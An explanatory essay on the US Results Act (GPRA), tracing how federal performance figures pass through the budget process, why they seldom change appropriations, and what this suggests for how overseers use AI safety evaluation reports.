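# Do Performance Figures Change Budgets? The US Results Act and What Its Record Suggests for AI Safety Reporting

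## What the Results Act requires and how the federal budget is made

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, known as GPRA or the Results Act, is a United States law that requires most federal agencies to set goals, measure how far they meet them and publish the results. Congress wanted the figures for the managers who run federal programs, and also for the President and itself, who together decide the programs' funding. People have disagreed for most of the law's life about whether the figures have changed funding decisions. The same question has recently come up for AI, because developers and government testers now report safety test results to regulators and legislatures, and it is far from clear that the recipients will spend anything differently because of them.

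Performance information is data on whether an agency or program is meeting its goals. An output is what an agency does, such as inspections, and an outcome is the change it seeks, such as fewer accidents. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that prepares the President's budget and oversees performance reporting. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's audit body, which reviews how agencies carry out the law.

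### Why Congress wanted the figures

In the law's opening findings, Congress said that waste was eroding public confidence, that federal managers lacked clear goals and good information, and that its own policymaking, spending decisions and oversight were "seriously handicapped by insufficient attention to program performance and results." The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' report *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993* (1993) cited a poll in which Americans believed, on average, that as much as 48 cents of every federal tax dollar was wasted. Charles Bowsher, then the head of GAO, had told the committee that his staff spent half their evaluation time working out what a program's goal had been and where the data were.

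Presidents had tried to connect spending with results before GPRA. McMurtry (2005), in *Performance Management and Budgeting in the Federal Government*, traces the idea from the first Hoover Commission after the Second World War through Lyndon Johnson's planning-programming-budgeting system, Richard Nixon's management by objectives and Jimmy Carter's zero-base budgeting, in which agencies described what they would do at several levels of funding. Congress had little part in these executive initiatives. GPRA was a statute, so a new administration could not simply drop it, and it required agencies to consult Congress about their goals.

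The law requires three documents:

- A strategic plan, which in the 1993 version looked at least five years ahead. It contains the agency's mission, its long-term goals, the resources it needs to reach them and the outside factors that could upset them.
- An annual performance plan, covering every program activity in the agency's budget, with measurable targets and the indicators that will track them. If an agency cannot put a number on a goal, OMB may let it describe in words what a minimally effective program and a successful one would look like.
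- An annual performance report, which sets actual results beside the targets. For each missed target the agency must explain the failure and give a schedule for putting it right. If the goal turns out to be infeasible, the agency must recommend what to do about that.

The first strategic plans were due in September 1997 and the first reports in March 2000.

None of these requirements ties an agency's funding to its performance figures. An agency that misses every target has to explain why, and Congress may then cut its budget, raise it or leave it unchanged. The committee thought the law's "greatest value" would be to program managers, who would learn what Congress and their superiors expected of them and get regular feedback. GPRA could therefore do much of what its sponsors hoped without changing any agency's budget.

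The 1993 act came closest to linking results with money in a trial that required at least five agencies to prepare "performance budgets" showing what results different amounts of money would buy. The committee preferred a trial because GAO had already warned it, after studying the states with the best reputations for this kind of budgeting, that legislators and officials there still divided up money mostly in the traditional way. OMB named the five pilot projects in August 1999, two years behind the original schedule. They included military recruiting, the Food and Drug Administration and reviews of whether people on disability benefits still qualified.

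OMB's account of the pilots, which McMurtry quotes, mostly lists practical problems. Budget accounts did not line up with performance goals. Nobody could say very precisely how a small annual change in funding affected results, especially outcomes, which take time and depend on outside events. Data often arrived too late for the budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Performance and Results Act* (2004) records that in January 2001 OMB declined to recommend that Congress make performance budgets compulsory.

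### One program's figure through a budget year

For each program that Congress funds annually, the President proposes an amount, called the President's request. Congress then enacts an amount, called the appropriation, which can be very different from the request.

Job Corps is a residential training program for low-income people aged 16 to 24. In April 2025 the Department of Labor (2025) published a "transparency report" on the program's costs and results. Using the traditional definition of a graduate, the department calculated that 32 percent of students graduated, at a cost of $187,653 each. Under the definition in the current workforce law, the rate was 38 percent and the cost $155,600. The report was separate from the department's GPRA reports, but cost per graduate is the same sort of performance information, and its path through the budget is unusually easy to follow.

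The cycle begins with the agency's request to OMB. Agencies normally send it in September, about 13 months before the fiscal year starts on October 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Executive Agencies in Budget Development*. For fiscal year 2027, OMB's *Section 25—Summary of Requirements* (2025) set the date at September 8, 2025. Agencies can use performance figures at this stage to support their proposals. OMB's *Section 51—Basic Justification Materials* (2025) tells them to discuss the evidence for major policies, "both positive and negative," including performance indicators, and to compare the benefits of additional money with its costs. OMB also decides what goes into the request and in what form, which the newsletter Notes on the Crises (2026), following the legal scholar Eloise Pasachoff, treats as a means of controlling agencies' policy. The Job Corps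 figure came too late for this stage. On the usual calendar, agencies' requests for fiscal year 2026 were due in September 2024, under the previous President and seven months before the transparency report came out.

OMB's examiners then review the request. Around the end of November they tell each agency what they have approved, a step called passback. An agency that disagrees can appeal to the examiner, to the OMB director or sometimes to the President, as the Congressional Research Service describes in *The Role of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB)*. Examiners may well weigh performance figures during this process, but outsiders will seldom know because the exchange is not public.

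By law the President's request should reach Congress by the first Monday in February, though Presidents often miss the date. For fiscal year 2026, an outline arrived on May 2, 2025, in a letter that OMB published as the *2026 Trump Discretionary Budget* (2025). The letter attributed the proposed amounts to "a rigorous, line-by-line review" of spending. The White House proposed closing Job Corps and, The Washington Times (2025) reported, used the program's "exorbitant per-graduate cost" in its public argument for doing so. The detailed request in the Department of Labor's *Job Corps* budget chapter was $176 million, 90 percent less than the $1.76 billion enacted for the year before.

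The request next goes to the appropriations subcommittees in the House and the Senate, each of which drafts the spending bill for a set of agencies. Streeter (1998), in *Government Performance and Results Act and the Appropriations Process*, wrote that their decisions generally depended on last year's amount, the President's request and Congress's own policy preferences. GPRA was supposed to add performance to these. A subcommittee can take up a figure in a hearing, in the bill or in the accompanying explanatory report, and it can also hear from people who dispute the figure. The NJCA, the association that represents Job Corps and so has a stake in the outcome, objected that the department had measured years when pandemic restrictions kept enrollment low. A half-empty welding class still needs its instructor, so fewer students mean a higher cost for each graduate. The objection is reasonable,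 although it does not establish what the program would cost per graduate when full.

When Congress then enacted the appropriation, it refused to close Job Corps, gave it $1.76 billion again and added language to protect individual centers, IBTimes UK reported. The President had cited the figure in his case for a 90 percent cut, but Congress did not make the cut.

Spending is the last stage, when an agency can act on a figure without waiting for the next appropriation. In 2025 the Labor Department announced that it would suspend Job Corps centers, citing its fiscal analysis and reports of serious incidents (Fox News, *Labor Dept to suspend Job Corps centers*). Because the department also cited the incidents, it is hard to say how much the cost figures influenced the decision. The President's 2027 budget again proposed eliminating the program.

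An ordinary GPRA figure goes through the same process, but more slowly. Agencies were to publish their results for fiscal year 2025 in early 2026, alongside the President's budget request for fiscal year 2027. They had sent their own 2027 requests to OMB in September 2025, before fiscal year 2025 ended. So a full year's results reach Congress in time to affect, at the earliest, funding for two fiscal years later, and the agency has to draw up its request for that funding without them.

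Budgets also affect performance targets. OMB's *Section 240—Agency Performance Planning and Reporting* (2025) says performance information "should inform agency budget decisions," but it also requires agencies to set targets at the level they think they can reach with the funding they have proposed, then revise them once Congress has acted. If a target and a budget fall together, the target may have fallen because the budget did. OMB's *Section 250—Agency Priority Goals* (2025) deliberately separates the goals that agency leaders care about most from funding by requiring that they depend mainly on good execution, "not new legislation or additional funding."

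### The PART ratings and the later laws

By 2002, some of GPRA's supporters in Congress were losing patience. McMurtry records that Representative Stephen Horn, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the law, warned that it would "remain largely a paper exercise" until decision-makers tied funding to results. President George W. Bush's OMB had prepared a response, the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), a questionnaire that scored individual programs from 0 to 100. Agency staff and an OMB examiner answered its yes-or-no questions together, and senior OMB officials settled any disagreement. One question was whether the program had a small number of specific, ambitious long-term goals that focused on outcomes.

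The questions fell into four sections, each with its own score out of 100, which OMB combined as follows:

PART score = 0.20 × purpose and design + 0.10 × strategic planning + 0.20 × management + 0.50 × results

A program with full marks for purpose, planning and management but none for results would therefore have scored 50. OMB also gave each program one of five grades: effective, moderately effective, adequate, ineffective, or "results not demonstrated." OMB gave the last grade to programs without acceptable measures or data. It did not mean that a program had failed, and some programs that received it had very high scores while others had very low ones. OMB published the first 234 ratings with the budget for fiscal year 2004 and had covered about 60 percent of federal programs two years later.

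PART was a separate OMB rating that drew on GPRA measures. OMB hoped it would create "a meaningful, systematic link between GPRA and the budget process," as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. But GPRA is a statute that requires agencies to publish their own results and send them to Congress as well as the President. A PART score was the White House's judgment of a program, and half of the score was based on things other than results. Findings from statistical studies that compare PART scores with budgets therefore may not apply to GPRA reports.

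The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, which became law in January 2011, was the first large rewrite of the law itself. As the Congressional Research Service explained in *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)* (2012), the new act kept the three documents but tied strategic plans to presidential terms and made each performance plan cover two years. Agencies and OMB now had to review progress on priority goals every quarter, OMB had to post results on a central website, and agencies had to consult congressional committees every two years. The act also in effect required agencies to revise their plans after Congress settled the budget, which the 1993 law had not done. It still contained little about program evaluation, meaning studies that try to establish whether a program caused a result. Performance figures alone cannot establish this. A job-training program, for example,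 can meet its employment target because the economy is booming.

A law can also stop being applied while it remains in force. In December 2020 OMB deleted its guidance to agencies on how to carry out the Act. OMB explained that Congress had "not held a hearing focused on performance data for years," according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers federal technology. OMB restored the framework in March 2021, under a new President.

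Nearly two years before OMB deleted the guidance, Congress amended GPRA again through the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act), which became law in January 2019. To address the gap in evaluation, the act requires the larger agencies to plan what they need to find out and which evaluations they will run. It also requires agencies to include in their strategic plans how they will build evidence and an assessment of their capacity to do it, as the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) notes in *Government Performance and Results Act*. For a while, OMB required a separate evidence submission with each budget request. It dropped that requirement in 2025 but still expects requests to draw on evidence.

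The *Federal Agency Performance Act of 2024* made the most recent changes. Agency heads must now review progress each year toward every goal in the strategic plan, and for the goals most at risk of being missed they must identify ways to improve, including changes to programs. Government-wide priority goals must come with references to whatever in the President's budget supports them. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026) found that OMB had made limited progress in putting the new requirements into effect. Under the heading "outdated pilot projects," the 2024 act also repealed the 1993 provision for performance-budgeting pilots, which was the only part of the original law that required anyone to show what more or less money would buy.

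### What counts as use

People who say that an agency's figures get used can mean very different things, and their evidence often supports a weaker claim than the one they make. In testimony on the bill, a Florida official told the Senate committee that the state's budget process was making increasing use of outcome information. As an example, the official said the department's report lay "on legislators desks" at appropriations meetings, which shows only that legislators had the report. The table distinguishes the degrees of use.

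| Degree | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone can read the figure | An agency posts its performance report online |
| Receipt | A decision-maker has the figure | The Florida report on legislators' desks |
| Citation | A decision-maker mentions the figure | The White House quotes Job Corps' cost per graduate |
| Use in reasoning | The figure enters the reasoning behind a decision, even if the decision stays the same | A subcommittee weighs a low graduation rate, blames the pandemic and keeps the funding level (hypothetical) |
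| Changed allocation | Someone gets more or less money because of the figure | A subcommittee moves money from weak training centers to strong ones (hypothetical) |

Only the last two count as use. Use in reasoning is the hardest degree for researchers to observe. A budget may stay flat whether or not anyone looked carefully at the figures, and it may move in step with a rating for some other reason. Job Corps' flat funding of $1.76 billion does not show whether Congress ignored the cost per graduate or considered it and disagreed.

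The motive for using a figure also matters. Use is purposeful when someone consults the figure to make a better decision. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs gave a hypothetical example in which visitors rate the national parks 3.7 out of 5, and the Park Service estimates that 5 percent more money would raise the score to 4.0 while a 5 percent cut would lower it to 3.5. Congress can then ask whether the improvement is worth the extra money and whether the estimate is sound.

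Political use means quoting a figure to win support for a position that rests on other grounds. The White House's treatment of Job Corps looks like political use, though the public record does not settle it. Officials were already arguing for closure when they quoted the program's cost, and they chose the most striking figure: some centers spent more than $400,000 per graduate, though the program's average was less than half that. The officials may also have been persuaded by the numbers. Even a figure quoted for political effect can change a listener's mind and so play a real part in that person's reasoning.

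Merely formal use means that an agency satisfies a requirement on paper without changing anyone's thinking. For example, the law requires each agency to identify its low-priority programs and explain the choice, which should help anyone looking for savings. But OMB tells agencies to meet this requirement by pasting in a standard sentence that refers readers to the President's budget. OMB also has agencies notify the President of a new performance report by emailing the OMB director a link.

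In AI safety, the reports come from AI developers and from government testing bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They contain the results of safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous capabilities, unsafe behavior or weak safeguards. They go to overseers, meaning regulators, legislatures and the testing bodies, which receive results as well as produce them. The results might change how much money, staff and computing power governments give to oversight, or companies give to safety work. Unlike a federal agency, an AI company mostly does not report to the people who fund it, so a legislature alarmed by a bad result cannot adjust the company's funding. It can give a regulator more staff or pass a law that makes the company spend more on safety, but both are less direct than changing a line in a budget.

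## Theories of why performance figures do or do not move money

GPRA assumes that Congress and the President will spend more sensibly if they know which programs work. Scholars of budgeting and of Congress have given several reasons to doubt this, most of them before the law existed. Some concern the figures, which may lack the information a budget decision needs, a problem that better measurement could fix. Others concern the people who receive the figures, who may gain nothing by acting on them. Better measurement would do little to change that.

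### Comparing unlike programs

The political scientist V. O. Key complained in *The Lack of a Budgetary Theory* (1940) that American writing on budgets was "singularly arid" on its most important question, how a government should decide "to allocate x dollars to activity A instead of activity B." Writers had instead worked out how to organize a budget office and lay out a request form. Because money is scarce, a government has to compare the value of an extra food inspector with that of an extra mile of road, and Key knew of no agreed way to do it.

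Key did expect measurement to help, though indirectly. Without even crude measures of efficiency, budget officials often resorted to approving individual items such as "three clerks, two messengers, seven stenographers." Good measures might free them to think about the relative value of services. But how efficiently an agency does something doesn't show whether it is worth doing. If a food agency meets 98 percent of its inspection target and a road agency meets 70 percent of its repaving target, officials still can't tell from those figures whether inspections are worth more than roads. If Key was right, performance figures should be most useful for choosing between programs with the same aim, such as two training schemes that both report their cost per graduate, and least useful for dividing money between departments.

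Aaron Wildavsky, in *Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), doubted that anyone could supply the missing theory. People want different things from government, so any rule for choosing between programs favors somebody's values. Votes, vetoes and bargaining decide whose preferences the budget reflects. Participants mostly accept last year's amounts and argue about modest increases and cuts, which keeps the number of disputes manageable. Acting on a rating that implied halving one program and doubling another would reopen many old bargains. On this view, a performance figure can still persuade an undecided legislator, but it serves as one side's argument and should usually change a program's funding by only a few percent.

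Poor performance figures probably affect some programs' budgets more than others. In *Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB*, a study of the White House's PART ratings, Gilmour and Lewis (2005) expected a bad rating to hurt small programs more than large ones, because large programs tend to have long histories and important constituencies, and OMB cannot cut them deeply without opposition. The same reasoning seems to apply to GPRA figures, although Gilmour and Lewis did not study those.

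### What a committee member gains by checking

Even when budgets change in small steps, a performance figure could in principle determine whether a step is up or down. Niskanen (1975), in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, gave a reason to think this often will not happen in Congress. Members represent particular places, and they tend to sit on the committees whose programs their constituents want. A member's district may have many factory workers who need retraining, or a large military base whose payroll could matter more to local voters than anything the base accomplishes. In both cases, the district gets much of the benefit while the whole country pays.

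The political scientist David Primo compares this to splitting a restaurant bill equally, which leads diners to order more than they would on separate checks. In a hypothetical case, a $100 million project produces $10 million of benefits, all in one of the 435 House districts. If the districts share the cost equally, that district pays about $230,000. Its representative has reason to support the project, even though the country loses $90 million. An accurate report showing that the project returns ten cents on the dollar would not change the representative's calculation.

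Ellig (2010), in *Ten Years of Results from the Results Act*, attributes Congress's limited interest in GPRA's figures to two incentives that discourage committee members from monitoring programs. The first is that some constituents profit from the waste itself, as when a factory builds weapons that the Defense Department says it does not need. The second is that members and their staff have limited time, and helping constituents get federal money benefits the district almost exclusively, while the benefits of checking whether a program works are spread across all taxpayers. A President needs votes from the whole country and so has more reason to care whether programs work. The theory therefore predicts that performance figures will influence the President's budget request more than the appropriation, and that committees will be least receptive when acting on a figure would cut spending in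 their members' districts.

Job Corps fits this prediction well, since Congress rejected the President's cut and protected individual centers, each of which is in a member's district. But Congress might have done the same if it had believed the program's defenders about the cost figures. Appropriations staff have also given practical reasons for rejecting performance-based budget formats, such as missing workload data, and someone who wanted to know what worked could have made the same complaint.

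The theory can easily be taken too far. Ellig accepts that members have some reason to monitor a program when their constituents depend on its results. A district with many laid-off workers, for example, needs training that leads to jobs. The theory also makes it odd that Congress passed GPRA at all. A plausible answer is that members lose no support at home by voting for performance in general, but may lose a lot by applying it to a local program. Ellig's proposed remedies follow the same logic and would not change the reports. One is a commission modeled on the body that Congress created in 1988 to choose military bases for closure, whose list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it. With a similar commission for programs, members could support effectiveness without voting against any particular program.

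### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984) argues that people who accused Congress of neglecting oversight were looking for the wrong activity. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators check an agency's work directly, which takes their own time. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for an affected group or constituent to report trouble, and then respond. This takes little effort, and an agency that expects an alarm may behave better in advance. As *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994) puts the argument, a lack of routine checking therefore does not show that Congress has lost control.

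Reading two dozen agencies' annual performance reports is routine monitoring, or "patrol" work. If legislators mostly respond to "alarms", meaning complaints from people affected by a program, they will leave the reports unopened in an ordinary year and turn to one when someone complains about a result in it. Counting how often legislators consult the reports would then understate the reports' influence, because the group that complained may have used them to build its case. The theory also implies that figures will matter most where a bad result hurts an organized group. If a program's results decline by 1 percent a year and the people harmed are scattered across the country, they may never raise an alarm.

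Legislators also have to decide whom to believe. They can inspect an agency themselves, read its own report or listen to a third party, and Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, find a serious drawback in each. Inspection takes time and defeats much of the purpose of delegating the work. The agency knows the most but may be reluctant to reveal it. A third party may mislead legislators for its own ends. Legislators can still learn something from people who might lie if they know enough about those people's motives. According to Bawn, a source is more credible if it takes an action that requires some sacrifice, faces a penalty for lying, or is known to want what Congress wants.

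Agencies write their own GPRA reports, so an agency that fears for its budget has a motive to pick easy targets and flattering measures. Gilmour and Lewis also expect agencies to resist measurement more when their budgets depend more on it. Tying money more closely to performance figures therefore makes the figures harder for legislators to trust.

Alarms can be biased because, as Bawn points out, the people who raise them are by definition affected by the agency's decisions, and usually hold more extreme views than either Congress or the agency. The distortion may be worse in the regulation of risk. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, argue that regulators will make biased and inconsistent decisions if politicians monitor them through signals that are crude compared with the problem, such as news coverage and complaints. News coverage of accidents, for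 example, leaves out those that a regulator prevented. A danger that has not yet hurt anyone has no victims to complain about it, so a routine check or a test result may be the only warning.

Patrols may also be more common than the theory implies. In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin (2023) found that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. But Selin treats much of this oversight as symbolic and as a way to send signals, and a committee can hold a hearing to send a message without considering any results.

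### The case for publishing figures anyway

Many of GPRA's early supporters hoped that publishing performance figures would change legislators' incentives. Annual reports would spare legislators the work of finding out how an agency was doing, and better-informed voters would reward members for programs that worked. Ellig judged in 2010 that this had not happened "to any great extent." Niskanen's argument may explain why. Making information easier to get helps people who already wanted it. A member who gains nothing from knowing that a program is wasteful will not want the information however easy it is to get, and a member whose district depends on the wasteful spending may prefer not to have it. Readily available figures should be more useful to journalists, auditors and campaigners, who already want to raise alarms and need evidence.

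Joyce (2003), in *Linking Performance and Budgeting*, makes a more modest case for what he calls performance-informed budgeting. The people who make budget decisions should weigh performance figures along with everything else, with no formula connecting scores to amounts. Joyce also thinks that skeptics have overlooked decisions made inside agencies. Most studies examined OMB and Congress, but agencies also make many decisions about money, both when they draft their requests and when they spend what they receive. The Veterans Health Administration, for instance, used performance data to move money among its 22 regional networks after Congress had set the total. If Joyce is right, researchers should find more use of performance figures inside agencies than in appropriations committees.

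Joyce's position is easier to defend than the hope that Congress would fund what works, partly because it is harder to refute, since a flat budget does not count against it. He does not claim that decision-makers will consider the figures of their own accord. He thinks the incentives of the people involved are probably the most important question.

### Why a bad score does not settle whether to cut

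A performance score does not show how much more a program would achieve with extra money, so even a legislator who cares only about results needs more than the score to set a budget. Suppose program A meets 40 percent of its target, program B meets 95 percent, and the legislator has $1 million to add to one of them. Rewarding success means giving it to B. But suppose the money would put 200 more people in steady jobs through A and only 20 more through B. Each additional person in a steady job would then cost $5,000 in A and $50,000 in B, and choosing B would mean 180 fewer people in steady jobs. This could happen if A is missing its target because it has too little money, while B has already reached nearly everyone it can help.

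The same 40 percent could have a different cause. If A teaches skills that no employer wants, another million might produce nothing, and the legislator should instead cut or redesign A.

In symbols, let R(b) be the number of outcomes a program produces with budget b, and let T be its target. Then:

score = R(b) / T

extra outcomes from a small increase Δb ≈ R′(b) × Δb

The score measures a program's present outcomes against a target, T, but the funding decision depends on R′(b), the rate at which outcomes rise with money. Two programs with identical scores can have very different rates. An agency can also raise its score by lowering T. And when A and B produce different kinds of outcome, the legislator faces Key's problem of deciding what each kind is worth.

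Joyce calls it "simple, but incorrect" to take money from programs that miss their targets and give it to those that meet them. Gilmour and Lewis add that a low budget can itself cause poor performance, by delaying investment and driving staff away. Cutting a weak program may not improve it, particularly if nobody else provides the service. Ellig accepts that the process cannot be automatic but still expects good information to affect budgets eventually, as legislators shrink at least some failing programs and move the money to better ones with similar goals. That seems fair, because although one puzzling appropriation proves very little, decades in which failing programs lost no money to better ones would be hard to explain only by uncertainty over whether a weak program needs less money or more.

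After GPRA's performance-budgeting pilots struggled to estimate this missing quantity, the Bush administration tried again through its management scorecard. Among other requirements for the top mark in linking budgets with performance, an agency had to be able to estimate, to within 10 percent, the marginal cost of changing its performance goals. Joyce thought that for the vast majority of programs, nobody understood the relationship between funding and performance well, even where the performance data were good.

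### When no result could change the decision

A performance figure can be directly relevant to a decision and still be too weak as evidence to change it. Suppose an overseer can spend $3 million on a measure that prevents a $10 million loss if a possible danger is real. The measure is worth funding only if the probability of danger is above 30 percent. An overseer who starts at 10 percent will not act unless the figure raises that estimate above 30 percent.

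Now a test becomes available that catches 60 percent of real dangers but also raises a false alarm in 20 percent of safe cases. In 1,000 such cases, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would correctly flag 60 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 180 of the safe ones, so only 60 of its 240 alarms would be real. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

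P(danger | alarm) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

An alarm raises the probability from 10 to 25 percent, still below the 30 percent at which the overseer would act. Without an alarm, it falls to about 5 percent. The overseer does nothing in either case, so paying for the test would waste money. If the test had the same detection rate but only 5 percent false alarms, an alarm would raise the probability above 30 percent and the overseer would act.

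| | 20% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per 1,000 cases | 240 | 105 |
| Probability of danger after an alarm | 25% | 57% |
| Probability of danger after no alarm | 5% | 4% |
| Average gain per case from acting on every alarm | −$120,000 | +$285,000 |

With the weaker test, an overseer who acted on every alarm would do worse than one who ignored the results. In this example, acting on an alarm is justified only if the false alarm rate is below about 16 percent.

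Lupia and McCubbins define learning as the difference between what someone believes before and after an event. By that definition, the overseer with the weaker test learns something from an alarm but is still right to carry on as before.

This conclusion depends on the assumptions, though. If the possible loss were $20 million, the threshold would fall to 15 percent and an alarm from the weaker test would justify action, so two overseers could reasonably treat the same result differently. If a second weak test's errors were independent of the first's, alarms from both would raise the probability to 50 percent, and dismissing each result separately would be a serious mistake. A cheaper response than full action, such as ordering a better test, may already be worthwhile at 25 percent.

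### Telling justified non-use from neglect

An overseer is justified in not using a result if they have good reason to believe that no plausible result would change the decision. Not using it is neglect if a result might have changed the decision and nobody checked. An overseer who reads about the alarm, revises the probability to 25 percent and holds off has used the result. Another who works out beforehand that neither result could change the decision is justified in leaving the report unopened. A third who never considered whether the result could matter has neglected the report, even if the test later proves too weak to affect the decision.

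Budget decisions can also rest on reasons other than performance. Joyce mentions that a program with poor evidence may still be a high priority, that an effective program may be a low one, and that people may not want the government to do something, however well it does it. Someone who opposes federal job training on principle, for example, doesn't need to know the graduation rate. But anyone can invent such a reason after making the decision.

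Whether ignoring a bad figure is a failure also depends on whose purposes count. Niskanen's committee member acts quite rationally in ignoring one if the aim is to get reelected, but is neglectful when judged by what the program is supposed to do for the public. A politician may also read a figure closely and bend it to fit an existing opinion, which is a different kind of failure.

All of these can produce the same flat budget, so an outsider needs other clues to tell them apart. One is whether the overseer said in advance what result would change the decision. Another is whether it asked for better data, such as a test with fewer false alarms or an estimate of what more money would buy. An overseer that ignores figures because they are weak should ask for stronger ones and use them when they arrive, while one with no incentive to look will not ask and will take little notice if the figures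 improve.

GPRA's first decade offers a rough test of this last point. Ellig's team at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University, scored 24 agencies' annual reports and estimated, by extrapolating from four of them, that average quality rose about 75 percent between fiscal years 1999 and 2008. Ellig found little evidence that congressional budget decisions changed as the reports improved. This supports the explanations based on incentives, but less than it might, because the reports were weakest at linking results to costs. Even the improved reports mostly lacked the number legislators would have needed to choose between programs.

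## What congressional documents show

Ellig's judgment that better reports had little effect on congressional budgets rests largely on committee documents. Appropriations committees produce hearing transcripts, spending bills, reports explaining the bills, and conference reports, which settle differences between the House and the Senate. Researchers who searched these documents for performance figures found few. But when the committees quarreled with the White House over the format of budget requests, they explained in some detail which figures they wanted.

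### The July 2000 hearing

In July 2000, a few months after agencies published their first GPRA reports, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the law. The witnesses included officials from GAO and OMB and an analyst from OMB Watch, a nonprofit watchdog. Representative Jim Turner, a Texas Democrat, asked them for an example of Congress using GPRA to make a funding decision, and none of them could give one, according to Daté's *Congress revisits GPRA's use within government*. Turner said he had "asked the question to make a point," and that GPRA needed to become "part of the culture of Congress."

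The witnesses' failure to name an example is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the first reports had come out only that spring, partway through the first appropriations cycle they could have affected. Maurice McTigue of the Mercatus Center testified that the reports did not yet contain complete or appropriate information, and that nobody could reasonably expect perfection at the first attempt. J. Christopher Mihm of GAO listed five things agencies still struggled with, including working out how budget decisions would affect performance. The witnesses also mostly watched appropriations from outside, so they might have missed an example. Still, committees had been able to use agencies' strategic plans since 1997, and people whose job was to monitor the law could not think of one case in which the documents it required had affected funding.

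### Counting mentions

Donald Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, studied congressional documents more systematically in *The Dynamics of Performance Management* (2008). According to Ellig's summary, Moynihan went through 3,257 single-spaced pages of appropriations bills, conference reports, and transcripts of oversight and appropriations hearings, and sorted the mentions of performance by topic.

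| Subject of the mention | Mentions | Pages per mention |
|---|---|---|
| A legislator asks an agency for more data | 109 | 30 |
| Expected or projected performance | 57 | 57 |
| What a program has actually achieved | 47 | 69 |
| A committee urges agencies to use performance information | 21 | 155 |

Only nine of the 47 references to actual achievement included a quantitative indicator, about one such reference for every 360 pages. Moynihan found no discussion in which legislators used the information themselves.

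Legislators asked for data more than twice as often as anyone referred to a result, which is weak evidence against the theory that they had no interest in performance. But asking takes little effort, and the counts do not show whether anybody read the answers. The counts may also miss questions about performance that don't use the word, such as a member asking why veterans wait six months for a decision on a disability claim.

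Frisco and Stalebrink (2008), in *Congressional Use of the Program Assessment Rating Tool*, searched committee reports from the 109th Congress for the White House's PART ratings. That Congress sat in 2005 and 2006 and approved the budgets for fiscal years 2006 and 2007. Frisco and Stalebrink found content related to PART in about 6 percent of the reports and concluded that Congress used it "on a limited basis."

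The 6 percent figure is hard to interpret. Committees report on many bills that fund no program, such as changes to criminal penalties, and those reports would not be expected to mention program ratings. If the sample included many of them, the share among reports that did deal with funding would be higher. But the figure would also count a report that mentioned PART only to restrict its use. Frisco and Stalebrink found that one subcommittee had banned the departments it funded from including PART information in their budget submissions for fiscal year 2008.

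Legislators may have doubted that PART would outlast the President who introduced it. Government Executive's *OMB seeks agency outreach on linking performance to budgets* (2004) raised the worry that lawmakers saw the assessments as "merely the latest management fad," and suggested that a law requiring regular program reviews might change their minds. The House Government Reform Committee approved such a bill 19 to 14 in March 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Program Performance Review*, but it never became law.

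The White House assigned the PART ratings, which gave legislators a further reason to ignore them that did not apply to GPRA reports. In June 2006 Senator Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, held a hearing on why Congress didn't use PART more. His own explanation, as reported in Nextgov's *Congress hears debate on PART's value* (2006), was "We're lazy." Adam Hughes of OMB Watch argued that Congress was right to ignore the ratings because they were subjective and biased toward the President's view of success. The heading of OMB Watch's account of the hearing says PART "should remain insignificant." In written testimony, Hughes added that Congress already had its own structures for this work, without PART's drawbacks.

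Laziness and distrust would both produce a low count, and the counts cannot separate them. Nor do they show how Congress treated GPRA reports.

### The fight over budget formats

During these ratings, OMB was also trying to put performance information in the budget request itself, where appropriators could hardly avoid it. GAO's *Performance Budgeting*, a staff study published in February 2005, followed the attempt at nine agencies and looked closely at four of them.

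One of two things OMB wanted to change was the budget justification, the document in which an agency explains its request to the appropriations subcommittees. For fiscal year 2004, OMB gave agencies guidance on reorganizing the justification. For fiscal year 2005, it required them to combine the justification and their annual GPRA performance plan into a single "performance budget," with the strategic plan as the template. An agency would present its request goal by goal, with the cost of each.

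The second was the appropriations account, the legal pot of money an agency spends from. The federal budget had about 1,100 of them, and they often didn't match programs. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid for its burial program out of six accounts, described in separate volumes of its request, so a reader could not easily see what the program cost. OMB encouraged agencies to redraw accounts, where possible, so that each covered the whole cost of a program. It expected managers to spend more carefully if they controlled everything their program used and had to pay for it. At NASA, for example, program budgets had left out civil servants' salaries, so civil servants looked "free" to program managers.

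Most of the appropriations subcommittees disliked the result. Their staff told GAO that the new justifications left out or obscured things they relied on:

- funding by program or by state, and how it had changed over the years
- spending by type of expense, such as salaries or travel
- workload, meaning how many cases or clients an agency handled
- the cost of each unit of work, such as a patient treated or an insurance claim processed.

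The staff got long narratives about goals instead. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) devoted more than 170 pages to its capital programs, which were a relatively small share of its budget, and about 20 pages to its much larger operations. Another agency listed its performance goals by number without properly identifying them. Some staff went back to the previous year's justification or built their own tables. An OMB examiner whom Moynihan interviewed described one committee as "outright hostile" and said the members thought the exercise had produced "a lot of paper but nothing they found useful."

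The committees' more serious objection was that some agencies could not track their spending by goal. VA's budget office, for example, used assumptions to divide costs among goals. A committee that appropriated money for a goal could not have reliably checked whether the agency had spent it on that goal.

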